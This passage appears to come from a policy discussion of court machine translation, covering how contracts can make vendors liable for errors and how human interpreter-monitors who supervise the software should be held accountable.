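The person harmed usually has no contract with the vendor, and the vendor may argue that it sold a general translation product that the court used for something else. The court can pursue the vendor more easily, provided the contract states what the product is for, sets a maximum rate of critical errors and makes the vendor pay for losses when it changes the software without notice. In an appeal, the vendor should also have to hand over logs and explain the system's behaviour, because otherwise it could refuse by claiming trade secrets.

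Monitors should be responsible for what a person can do, which is to listen, stop the software and report errors. A monitor who leaves the room while the software is running, or hides an error, breaches that duty and could lose a credential. Missing one plausible-sounding error in three hours of testimony should not be treated the same way, particularly if the court denied the monitor a break. If courts blamed monitors for every missed error, fewer interpreters would take the job, and those who did would have a reason to hide mistakes they noticed late. The log of breaks and interventions protects careful monitors because it can show that the court gave one person a workload that required two.
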